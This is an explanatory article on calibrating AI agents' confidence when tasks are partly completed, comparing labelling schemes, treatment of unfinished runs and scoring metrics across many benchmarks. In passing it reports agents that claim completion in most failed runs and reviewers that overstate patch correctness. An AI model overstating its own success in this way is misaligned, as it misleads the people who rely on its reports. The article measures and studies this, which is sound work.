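# What to score an AI agent's confidence against when a task is only partly done

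## Confidence in an agent's run, and what it is scored against

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, calling other programs, querying databases and writing messages. It chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. Agents fail often enough that the people who deploy them want a number for each attempt that estimates how likely it is to turn out well. This number is the agent's confidence. Researchers check it much as meteorologists check a forecast, by collecting many of these numbers and comparing them with what happened.

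An agent's task often has several parts, and the agent may finish only some of them. Someone then has to decide what counts as the outcome, and the same confidence can score very well or very badly depending on that decision. Rain forecasts seldom have this problem, because people rarely dispute whether it rained.

### Runs, graders and labels

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state of whatever the agent was working on. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this a "trial". It separates a trial's transcript, everything the agent wrote and received, from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If a flight-booking agent finishes by telling the customer that the seat is booked, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Uncertainty Quantification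 in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of agent to show how a run differs from a single answer to a question. During a run, the agent can ask about dates and budget and look up records, so it can know much more by the final booking than it did at the start.

A grader is whatever judges the final state: a set of software tests, a check of the database, a person, or another language model. The label is the number a run receives as its outcome, and researchers score confidence against it. A task can have several graders, and Anthropic lists different ways to combine them: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach some threshold, or a mixture of both. The label depends on which method is used, so two teams could run identical tests on identical runs and record different labels.

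### Where the confidence comes from

An estimator is any method that gives a run a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest method is to ask the agent, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they prompted agents after each task for a number from 0 to 100. Other estimators use the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens, the small units it writes in. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) combines these probabilities across an agent's actions. A trained predictor learns from past runs with known outcomes which signs go with success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of the whole run as signs, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the model's internal activations.

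What a confidence number means depends on how it was produced. For a trained predictor, the meaning comes from the labels in its training data, and for a method that looks up a track record, it comes from the stored outcomes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compute half of their estimate as the share of successes among the 50 most similar past runs. If the stored outcomes were amounts of work done instead of successes and failures, the same calculation would return an average amount of work done. Token probabilities are not tied to recorded outcomes in this way, and Bouchard and Chauhan caution that the raw values are not calibrated probabilities of success. The meaning of a number that an agent states in words depends on how the agent interpreted the question, which can be hard to know.

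### Four scores

Write cᵢ for the confidence in run i, yᵢ for its label, and n for the number of runs.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and outcome. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) restate the standard definition in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, under which a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p turn out correct. To also cover labels between 0 and 1, the definition can be widened to require that runs with confidence p have an average label of p. Good calibration alone does not make an estimator useful. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good run from a bad one.

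The crudest measure of calibration is the mean gap:

mean gap = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive value means overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) calls the quantity "overconfidence", and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calls it the "mean signed calibration gap". In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents how likely a finished software patch was to be correct. Agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, since superseded, answered 73% on average, while 35% of the patches were correct, a mean gap of 38 percentage points.

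Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents much of that by sorting runs into bins of similar confidence and taking the absolute gap in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |average label in bin k − average confidence in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of runs in bin k. ECE is never smaller than the size of the mean gap, and it can be much larger. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates three quarters of the way through its runs, the mean gap was −10 points and the ECE was 21 points, so the model was underconfident on average but overconfident in some bins. The drawback of ECE is that it depends on the bins. Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of bins or their boundaries can change which method scores best.

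The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

When labels are 0 or 1, an estimator minimizes its expected squared error by giving the true chance of success. If that chance is q and the estimator gives c, the expected squared error is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which simplifies to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on c, so the expected error is lowest when c = q.

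The last score ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. This is discrimination, how well confidence ranks better runs above worse ones, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

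Here c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen success and c⁻ that of a randomly chosen failure. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence, while Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page documenting a closely related set of metrics, adds half a point for each tie. An estimator that gives every run the same confidence would therefore score 0 under the printed formula and 0.5 under the web page's. Both sources also report 1 − ECE and 1 − Brier score so that higher is better, so their figures must be converted before they are compared with standard ECE and Brier scores.

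Each of these formulas needs a label for every run, even if it only divides runs into successes and failures. The formulas don't determine what the label should record. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses ECE, the Brier score and AUROC to score an agent's stated probability that completing a task is warranted, and the label is whether the task was feasible or blocked. The formulas for the mean gap, ECE and the Brier score would also work unchanged with a label of 0.75, but it is less clear whether the result should be called calibration. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) argues that calibration is well defined for binary outcomes and that measures for continuous outcomes still need work.

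When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Calibration improved markedly when they restricted the analysis to the 26 verified tasks. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because dropping tasks also changes which runs are scored, but it is hard to doubt that wrong labels can make a good confidence estimator look bad.

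### Two meanings of "70% confident"

Even with a flawless answer key, it can be unclear how to label a run that is only partly done. For example, an office assistant has a four-part task: book a meeting room, invite the attendees, order lunch, and file the expense request. It does everything except order lunch and reports 70% confidence.

The agent's 70% could mean that it saw a 70% chance of having finished the whole task. It had not, so the label is 0 and the squared error is 0.49. The 70% could also mean that the agent expected to have earned about 70% of the credit, in which case the label is the share of the task that is done, from 0 to 1. If each of the four parts earns a quarter of the credit, the three finished parts give a label of 0.75 and a squared error of only 0.0025.

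Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) described this ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* for long written answers, which can also be partly right. They observed that a score of x% could mean x% confidence that the answer is fully correct, or full confidence that the answer is x% correct. The second reading is a little looser for an agent's run, since an agent can expect 70% of the credit without being at all sure of getting exactly that much.

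Expected credit and the chance of complete success can differ widely, and neither can be calculated from the other without knowing how the parts fail. Expected credit is the average of the chances of finishing each part. The chance of complete success cannot exceed the chance of finishing the hardest part, so it is never higher than that average. If the four parts succeed independently, each with a 70% chance, expected credit is 70% and the chance of complete success is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the parts always succeed or fail together, both are 70%. An expected credit of 70% on this task is compatible with any chance of complete success from zero to 70%. Conversely, a 70% chance of complete success implies an expected credit between 70% and 92.5%, because a failed run can still earn up to three quarters of the credit.

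Researchers usually define confidence in all-or-nothing terms. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), for instance, defines it as the probability that the run ultimately succeeds, and labels a run 1 only if the agent solves the task. The agent's prompt doesn't always make this clear. For the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues ask for confidence "in the correctness of your solution" and suggest considering, among other things, whether the agent completed all necessary steps. Their prompt gives no rule for a task that is three quarters done. An agent that answered 70 because it expected partial credit would have followed the instructions, but the scoring would still count it as overconfident. Bouchard and Chauhan remove this ambiguity by explicitly telling the model that partial completion counts as failure.

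Explicit wording is clearly the better practice, but it does not eliminate miscalibration. With it, the ECE of the stated confidences still ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across twenty pairings of model and dataset. So a misunderstanding about partial work cannot explain all of agents' poor calibration. It is an open question how much it explains when the prompt leaves room for one.

Zhang and colleagues give an illustrative record in which an agent has to order the week's groceries and add the delivery slot to its owner's calendar. The cart matches the list and the calendar event exists, but the delivery date has defaulted to today because the agent left out the slot. The agent states a confidence of 0.90, and the recorded outcome is 0. A grader who gave credit for the cart would have recorded a higher outcome, but an owner who is away from home today might agree with the 0.

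### Four families of label, and ten runs

People who grade agents have four broad kinds of label to choose from.

- Strict success gives a run 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.
- Checkpoint credit gives a run the share of the task's separately verifiable parts that it completed, sometimes with weights.
- A rubric score combines judgments on a list of criteria, usually weighted, into one number.
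- A graded outcome is a measurement on a continuous scale with no natural pass line, such as speed or cost.

This example uses ten invented runs so that readers can check the effect of the choice by hand. In each run, an agent attempts a four-part office task, and each part is worth a quarter of the credit. Two estimators, A and B, each give every run a confidence.

| Run | Parts finished | Credit | Strict success | Confidence, A | Confidence, B |
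|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | .9 | .3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | .8 | .3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | .6 | .3 |
| 4 | 3 | .75 | 0 | .9 | .3 |
| 5 | 3 | .75 | 0 | .8 | .3 |
| 6 | 3 | .75 | 0 | .7 | .3 |
| 7 | 2 | .5 | 0 | .6 | .3 |
| 8 | 2 | .5 | 0 | .5 | .3 |
| 9 | 1 | .25 | 0 | .4 | .3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .3 | .3 |

Run 6 is the example in which the assistant forgot lunch. Runs 4 to 6 are near misses, which earn high credit but don't count as strict successes. For ECE, each distinct confidence value has its own bin. Ten equal-width bins would group these runs the same way.

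Strict success across the ten runs is 30%. Mean credit is 65%, and so is estimator A's mean confidence.

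## Full success as the label, and runs that end before a verdict

Under strict success, run 6, in which the office assistant forgot only lunch, gets the same label as run 10, in which it finished nothing. Strict success is one setting of a more general rule. Someone chooses a pass line L, and a run's label is

y = 1 if credit ≥ L, and y = 0 otherwise.

Strict success sets L to full credit. Lowering L to 0.75 would raise the number of successes among the ten invented runs from three to six, and lowering it to 0.5 would raise the number to eight.

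Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) define success this way in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. They add up the rewards a robot collects during a run and count the run as a success if the total reaches a threshold c, which can lie anywhere from zero to the maximum. They write that the total must surpass c, but their formula also accepts a total equal to c. Strict success, where c is the maximum, is possible only under the formula because no run can surpass full credit.

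Many environments give a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing before that. The total reward is then always 0 or 1, so it is easy to overlook that someone chose a threshold for success, and the expected reward equals the chance of success. With graded rewards the two can differ, and an estimator has to forecast the chance of reaching the threshold c.

### Full credit in a simulated shop

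In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent receives a shopping request, searches the catalogue, selects options such as colour and size, and buys a product. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VH-GPO*, set out the formula that grades the purchase:

credit = t × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

Here t, between 0 and 1, measures how well the type of product matches the request. A and O are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and a and o are the numbers that the purchase matches. p is 1 if the price is within the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. For example, a customer wants a cotton, machine-washable shirt in blue, size medium, for under $40. That request has two attributes, two options and a price limit, so a shirt that matches in everything but size earns 4/5. Because t multiplies everything else, a product of entirely the wrong type earns 0, even if it is blue and under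 $40. An agent that never buys anything also earns 0.

Li and colleagues, who trained shopping agents with occasional help from a teacher model, report both the average credit and the success rate. They count a run as a success only if the agent completes a purchase with a credit of exactly 1. Their larger agent averaged 0.888 in credit and succeeded in 79.7% of runs, so the failed runs, including any in which the agent bought nothing, must have averaged about 0.45. Two of the rival training methods, HGPO and GraphGPO, rank in opposite orders on the two measures, although the differences are smaller than the variation between training seeds. The task reward during training was also all-or-nothing, with 10 points for a purchase with full credit and none for anything less.

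*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes a logged purchase that earned partial credit even though the shirt was not available in the requested color or size. The customer wanted a men's shirt in purple, size x-small, for under $40, with several details of fabric and cut. The agent opened a listing that came in black, navy, dark heather, neon pink and royal blue, with small as the smallest size. It selected the men's fit and bought the shirt, and the store gave the purchase a score of 0.727.

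That decimal is 8/11, which would fit a shirt that matched eight of eleven requested terms, but other combinations give the same number. The log does not include the store's internal list of terms, so Liu and colleagues decline to attribute the score to particular matches. The purchase is a failure under strict success, and the customer would surely agree, but it would count as a success with a pass line at 0.7.

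Full credit can also be questionable. In another run from the same log, an agent was looking for makeup palettes that were easy to apply, cruelty-free and long-lasting. Just before buying, it wrote that the results did not match its goal. It bought one anyway and received a credit of 1. An estimator that took the remark as a sign of low confidence would have scored badly on this run. The log does not show whether the remark or the formula was closer to what the customer wanted.

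### A pass line just below the maximum

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 scientific workflows, each requiring several deliverables, such as tables, figures, code and a report. Each task had its own grader, which awarded up to 100 points. For some criteria, the score was the average of three judgments by a language model. Averaging can leave a complete submission slightly below 100, so the pass line is 99.9.

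Su and colleagues state that the missing tenth of a point allows for numerical variation and does not relax any requirement. But if the judge gives all or nothing for a criterion, one dissenting judgment out of three removes a third of that criterion's points. Any criterion worth more than 0.3 points then needs a unanimous verdict, so a slightly inconsistent judge can fail a complete submission.

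Very few runs passed. Among twelve models that were at or near the frontier in the summer of 2026, the highest average score was 87.9, and the highest pass rate was 20.6%, or 20 of 97 tasks. On the six electrochemistry tasks, the best average was 94.9, but no agent passed any of them.

*FrontierChallenge* did not ask agents for a confidence, but it measured something close to one by searching the final messages of 970 runs for language that claimed completion. Such language appeared in 90.1% of the runs that passed and in 75.5% of the 849 that did not. The pass rate was 12.5% across all runs and works out to about 14.5% among those that claimed completion, so the claim is almost useless as a sign of full success. It was somewhat more common in failed runs that scored above 50 than in those that scored below, so it may have tracked partial progress a little.

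### What confidence studies count as a success

It is often hard to find out what studies of agents' confidence did with a run that was partly successful.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that typically involve several files. One agent proposed a patch, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, 22% of the patches succeeded, while the reviewers predicted 77% on average. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 27% and 61%. Both models have since been superseded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches put it below 30%.

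The authors mention no partial credit, so a patch that does most of the job gets the same label as one that does nothing. One of their examples, a patch that failed, looks like a near miss. The task was to make a search identifier available in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the software fetches, and the reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out of the response.

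Without a record of partial credit, nobody can tell how many of the failures were near misses. But near misses don't excuse the overconfidence, because the reviewers' prompt asked for the probability that the patch was correct, which is hard to read as a question about the share of work done.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu also use a binary label, which is 1 if the agent succeeds at the task or its answer matches the reference solution. Most of their eight benchmarks consist of questions with a definite answer, so strict success is less contentious there than for an office task. They fitted a simple statistical model to 48 features of the token probabilities in a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for the fitted model, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The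 fitted model mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and was not much better at telling successes from failures.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether each answer was right. It agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample, so perhaps 5–10% of the labels are open to dispute. The paper's description of the experiments gives no rule for partly right answers.

Oh and colleagues define the outcome more generally, as a reward that can be any real number. They require that runs with a higher reward have lower uncertainty on average. With graded rewards, a good estimator would have to assign less uncertainty to near misses than to hopeless failures, on average. But they note that the reward is commonly binary, and in that case the requirement does not rank the failures. They tested three estimators on four model-domain pairs from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service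 as τ-bench does. The AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.685, with many values close to guessing. They do not explain in their main discussion how the benchmark labels a request that the agent only partly fulfils.

The missing detail matters more in WebShop, where the environment itself gives partial credit. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step, remember those statements, and reconsider an action when confidence was low. They used the last stated confidence as one forecast for the whole run. With this forecast, the ECE in WebShop was 0.335 for a standard agent and 0.188 for theirs, and the Brier score fell from 0.288 to 0.242. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.306 to 0.174. The description of the experimental setup does not say what score counts as success in WebShop, so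 a reader cannot tell from it whether the purchase that earned 0.727 would have counted as one.

Hathidara, in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, treats success in WebShop as binary, but here too the setup description omits how much credit a purchase needs to count as a success. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state a confidence that matched the outcome. On recorded WebShop runs, the AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.850, and on live ALFWorld runs, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

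Hathidara also argues for this kind of label. A long task usually has many valid solutions, so several actions can be right at the same point. That makes it unclear what a "correct" step would be, and only the eventual outcome is well defined. In a supporting example from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, the first action of a two-step task earns the whole reward and the second makes no difference. A perfect agent can choose its second action by tossing a coin, so its confidence in that action is only 50% even though every run succeeds.

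This is a good argument against scoring confidence step by step, but it does not show that the outcome has to be binary, since a final credit of 0.727 is also an eventual outcome. Using strict success as the label requires a separate reason to ignore partial credit. In a shop, that reason might be that the customer will return the shirt.

### Three ways to treat an unfinished run

A step limit can turn a slow success into a failure. In WebShop, Li and colleagues allowed their agents 15 steps, while Zhang, Choubey and colleagues allowed 50. An agent that needs 20 steps to buy the right product succeeds with a limit of 50, but with a limit of 15 its run ends before it buys anything. Time limits, spending limits and crashes can also end a run before the agent submits its work.

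The simplest way to handle an unfinished run is to count it as a failure. Another is to drop it from the data. A third is to treat it as censored, a term from survival analysis, where a study often ends before researchers have seen every patient's outcome. For an agent, this means recording where the run stopped and marking its outcome as unknown.

The best forecast depends on which of the three treatments is used. Suppose agents finish a certain kind of task within the limit 60% of the time, and half of the finished runs succeed. The other 40% hit the limit, and a quarter of those would have succeeded with more time. Suppose also that an estimator has only these rates as input and gives the forecast with the best expected Brier score.

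- If unfinished runs count as failures, it should answer 30%, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- If the researcher drops them, it should answer 50%, the success rate among finished runs.
- If the forecast concerns what would happen without the limit, it should answer 40%, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Each of the three answers is correct for a different question. A customer who will pay for at most 15 steps wants to know the chance of a correct purchase within that limit, which is 30%. WebShop's formula also works this way, since an agent gets no reward until it buys. Someone who can raise the limit may care more about the 40%. Probably few people, if any, need the 50% before a run starts, because nobody knows yet whether the run will finish.

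An unfinished run can still meet the standard of strict success. The office assistant might complete all four parts and reach the limit just before it reports that it is done. A grader that checks only the final state would find the room, invitations, lunch order and expense request all in place.

The ten invented runs can illustrate the effect on the scores. Suppose runs 8, 9 and 10 hit a step limit and the label is strict success. The mean gaps below are in percentage points.

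| Treatment of runs 8–10 | Success rate | Mean gap, A | Mean gap, B | Brier score, A | Brier score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | +35 | 0 | .301 | .210 |
| Drop | 43% | +33 | −13 | .359 | .261 |
| Censored, with a 1/3 chance of success each | 40% | +25 | −10 | .321 | .250 |
| Censored, with no estimate | 30–60% | +5 to +35 | −30 to 0 | .301–.361 | .210–.330 |

Estimator B has a mean gap of zero when the three runs count as failures, but it looks underconfident by 13 points when the researcher drops them. Dropping them also worsens both Brier scores, because it removes low-confidence runs that had counted as failures. The data alone can establish only the range in the last row, which extends from all three runs failing to all three succeeding.

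The third row needs an estimate of q, the chance that a stopped run would have succeeded if it had continued. The stopped run then has the same expected squared error as an ordinary run with success probability q, so the best confidence is again c = q. If q is 0, that error is c², the same as if the run were scored as a failure.

### Counting and dropping in WebShop

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) compared the treatments in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, using real runs of an agent built on Gemma 4 31B on 500 WebShop tasks. They set aside 192 runs that ended because the agent's output was malformed. Of the remaining 308, the agent finished 163 and hit the step limit in 145.

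The researchers used the logarithmic score, which is ln c for a success and ln(1 − c) for a failure, where c is the confidence. The score is never positive, values closer to zero are better, and its unit is the nat. The agent stated a confidence at every step. The researchers recalibrated these numbers and averaged the scores within each run, giving early steps more weight.

The average score was −0.816 nats with the stopped runs dropped and −0.657 with all 308 runs included, a difference of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). Always answering 50% scores −0.693 whatever the outcome, so the same confidences score worse than a constant 50% when the stopped runs are dropped and better when they are included.

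The larger sample added no information about how the stopped runs would have ended. Raghu and colleagues derive an exact censored score that uses q, and they test it separately by continuing runs from the point where they stopped. For the WebShop comparison they had no estimates of q, so they set it to zero, which they call a pessimistic approximation. This is arithmetically the same as counting each stopped run as a failure, so the shift of 0.159 is the difference between dropping unfinished runs and counting them as failures. They also prove that the approximation, unlike the exact score, rewards forecasting the chance that the agent will both finish in time and succeed.

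The direction of the shift depends on the estimator. The reported averages imply that the 145 stopped runs averaged about −0.48 nats, the score a constant confidence of 38% would earn on runs that all fail. Because these confidences were fairly low, labelling the stopped runs as failures drew only a small penalty and raised the overall average. An estimator based on token probabilities had an average confidence above 50%, and the same change lowered its score by 2.07 nats. The treatment of unfinished runs could therefore change which estimator a researcher favours.

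### When dropping runs biases the result

Dropping unfinished runs does not distort calibration measurements if those runs are like the finished ones in two ways. Among runs with the same confidence, the unfinished ones would have succeeded as often as the finished ones did. The mix of confidences must also be the same in both groups, or the mean gap and the ECE will give some confidence levels too much weight. Random server failures would meet both conditions.

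A step limit usually does not remove runs at random, because it cuts off the long ones, which tend to be difficult. In WebShop, the stopped runs lasted 30.0 steps on average and the finished ones 9.88, yet the average confidence in the two groups differed by only 0.007. If the stopped runs would have succeeded less often, the estimator's confidence did not reflect their difficulty, and dropping them hides that error. The success rate at each level of confidence then looks too high, and an overconfident estimator looks better calibrated than it is. Run length is only indirect evidence of difficulty, however, since some of the stopped agents may have been progressing slowly toward success.

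Raghu and colleagues make two assumptions for their censored score, and these justify scoring stopped runs with q but not leaving them out. The first is that, for a given task, the limit does not depend on how long the agent would have needed. The second is that, given everything that happened up to the stop, the stop itself provides no further information about the eventual outcome. They count a fixed limit as meeting the first assumption because it is the same for every run. A monitor that halts runs because they are going badly violates that assumption. Even when a fixed limit satisfies both assumptions, leaving out the runs it stops removes long runs from the data.

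The 192 runs with malformed output are harder to handle. Raghu and colleagues excluded them because such errors come from the agent itself and plausibly go together with failure, which would violate their assumptions. That is a sound reason not to treat the runs as censored, but dropping them means the results for the remaining 308 runs apply only to an agent that never makes this kind of error, while the real one did so in 38% of its runs. For a user who wants to know whether a purchase will go through, counting those runs as failures would seem more natural. Raghu and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose their exclusion criteria, and point to statistical methods for stops that carry information about the outcome. They also limit their method to binary outcomes, so it cannot yet handle a stopped run that has already earned partial credit, as run 8 has.

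When something outside the agent ends a run, whether to count that run depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Five runs in *FrontierChallenge* contained only a failed login to the model provider's service. The researchers excluded these runs when they graded how well the agents had worked, since there was no work to grade, but kept all 97 tasks in the denominator of the pass rate.

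## Credit for completed checkpoints

Unlike strict success, checkpoint credit gives a near miss a higher label than a run that achieved nothing. The difference depends on the choice of checkpoints, also called milestones or subgoals, and the weight given to each. These choices can change a single run's label from 0 to above 0.8.

### Writing and checking the parts

The people who design a task usually write its checkpoints too. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 175 tasks set in a simulated software company. In one, the agent has to set up JanusGraph, a graph database, and run it as a local server. It earns 1 point for copying the code, 3 for building the program, which requires changing a configuration file, and 2 for running a server that responds. Writing all the tasks took 20 people about 3,000 hours. Someone who had not written the tasks then checked that the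 points for each part reflected its relative importance. Most of the graders are short programs that inspect files, websites or the agent's actions, but 29% of the tasks also use a language model as a judge.

A checkpoint can contain several smaller checks, or steps. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task asks for a school presentation on the history of video games. Its four checkpoints cover the title slide (6 steps), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the images (4). One step checks whether the title is dark orange.

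A coding agent drafted the grading programs for KNOWS. Every draft contained mistakes or left out steps, so people corrected it against a handmade model solution. The finished programs still disagreed with an expert on 18 of 100 sampled steps. Such errors affect strict success more than partial credit. In a typical task of about 25 steps, one wrongly rejected step turns a complete success into a failure but lowers the share of correct steps by only 0.04.

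*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with about 27 checkpoints per task. Two annotators complete each task, and several strong agents attempt it because their runs can reveal solutions that the task's writer did not expect. The designers looked for checks that wrongly give or withhold credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the waypoints, a driving route wrongly receives credit. A rigid check can also reject a correct file because of a harmless formatting difference.

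Some tasks don't have a separate verdict for each requirement. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by the share of requirements it met, but 36 of its 74 tasks have a checker that judges only the website's final state as a whole. All requirements of such a task get the same verdict, so the share is always 0 or 1. An average over the 74 tasks therefore mixes partial credit with strict success, and a confidence number would have to mean different things on different tasks.

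### Turning checkpoints into a label

The simplest label is the number of completed checkpoints divided by the total. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses this fraction but allows one criterion to be a prerequisite for another. If the prerequisite fails, so does the criterion that depends on it. If the invitations in the office task depended on the room booking, a run that did everything except book the room would earn 0.5 instead of 0.75.

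With weighted points, the label is the points earned divided by the points available. A run that only copies the JanusGraph code gets a label of 1/6, or 0.17, while equal weights would give it 0.33.

When checkpoints contain smaller steps, the scorer must also choose how to credit those steps. Gill and colleagues report three kinds of partial credit as well as strict success. The table shows all four labels for an invented video-game deck with one wrong step in each checkpoint. It also shows them for a real deck by Comet, the best agent in their tests, and for Comet's average over all tasks.

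| Label | Invented deck | Comet's deck | Comet's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 0 | .14 | 35.4% |
| Share of steps correct in each checkpoint, averaged | .80 | .54 | 70.0% |
| Share of all steps correct | .82 | .59 | 64.7% |

Gill and colleagues call Comet's deck practically unusable, although more than half of its steps were correct. An estimator that gave the deck a confidence of 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.0001 if scored against the share of correct steps, 0.21 against the share of fully correct checkpoints, and 0.36 against strict success.

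Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, measure progress through a fixed order of subgoals. For "put a clean egg in the microwave", the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it, and put it in the microwave. The progress rate after step t is

progress = the highest value, over all states sᵢ up to step t, of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

Here K is the number of subgoals, and f is 1 if the state matches subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. The researchers labelled the subgoals by hand and used text patterns to check whether the agent had reached each one. They rewrote about 5% of the problems so that every task had only one valid sequence. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, they compared the current state directly with the goal.

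Four of the authors also rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores on every task, which is good evidence that the rate measures how far a run got. The raters did not judge whether an unfinished result would be of any use.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) adapts the progress rate to conversations with a user and has a language model judge the subgoals. It also reports the best progress over several attempts. This maximum is a poor label for confidence in a single run because it rises with the number of attempts even if the agent stays the same.

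Xu and colleagues wanted to reward partial work while strongly favouring full completion. Their label is

label = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the run passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In the paper's worked example, an agent earns 4 of 8 points and receives 0.25. The bonus for full completion in effect halves the credit of every incomplete run, so no run can score between 0.5 and 1. In the ten invented runs, the label of run 6 falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The average label falls from 0.65 to ½ × 0.65 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.475, so it no longer matches estimator A's average confidence of 0.65.

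Such a score can differ from the share of work done. The best agent in the paper, built on the long-superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% and fully completed 30.3% of the tasks. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the points on average.

### Checklists built from the task text

Writing checkpoints by hand is slow, and many existing collections of runs have only pass or fail labels. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) introduces a way to add partial credit to finished runs. People write general rules once, and a language model follows them to turn each task's instruction and official tests into a list of requirements, without reading any of the runs.

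Each item must quote the instruction word for word and specify whether to verify the requirement with an official test, a new program that someone could write, or judgment. A separate program confirms that the quotation appears in the instruction and that the named test exists. For the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark of tool use, the method produced 713 items, 82% of which named an official test.

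A second language model then reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, so an agent cannot earn credit just by announcing that it has finished. The model abstains when the log does not settle the matter, and the calculation leaves those items out:

credit = items marked yes / items marked yes or no

An item with missing evidence can be dropped or counted as a failure, just as an unfinished run can. With two items marked yes, one no and one abstention, the credit is 0.67 if the abstention is dropped and 0.5 if it counts as a failure. Qin and colleagues tried the harsher rule in a version of the score that includes the official result. It widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they rejected it because the improvement came from treating a lack of evidence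 as evidence of failure.

The checklist credit agrees with human judgment somewhat better than the alternatives. Five annotators compared runs of the same task, drawn from 96 runs across 12 tasks. The checklist matched their preferences in 73.0% of the comparable pairs, while a language model scoring each run as a whole matched them in 61.3%. An older method that also writes a checklist for each task reached 69.1%, so quoting the text and linking to tests may account for only a small part of the gain over the overall score. Checklist credit had a correlation of only 0.38 with the annotators' ratings of progress.

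Qin and colleagues also tested how well the credit separates runs that pass the official tests from runs that fail. The AUROC was 0.689 for the checklist and 0.619 for the single overall score. On identical runs, the difference was smaller, at 0.056 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.118), so the checklist may have no advantage.

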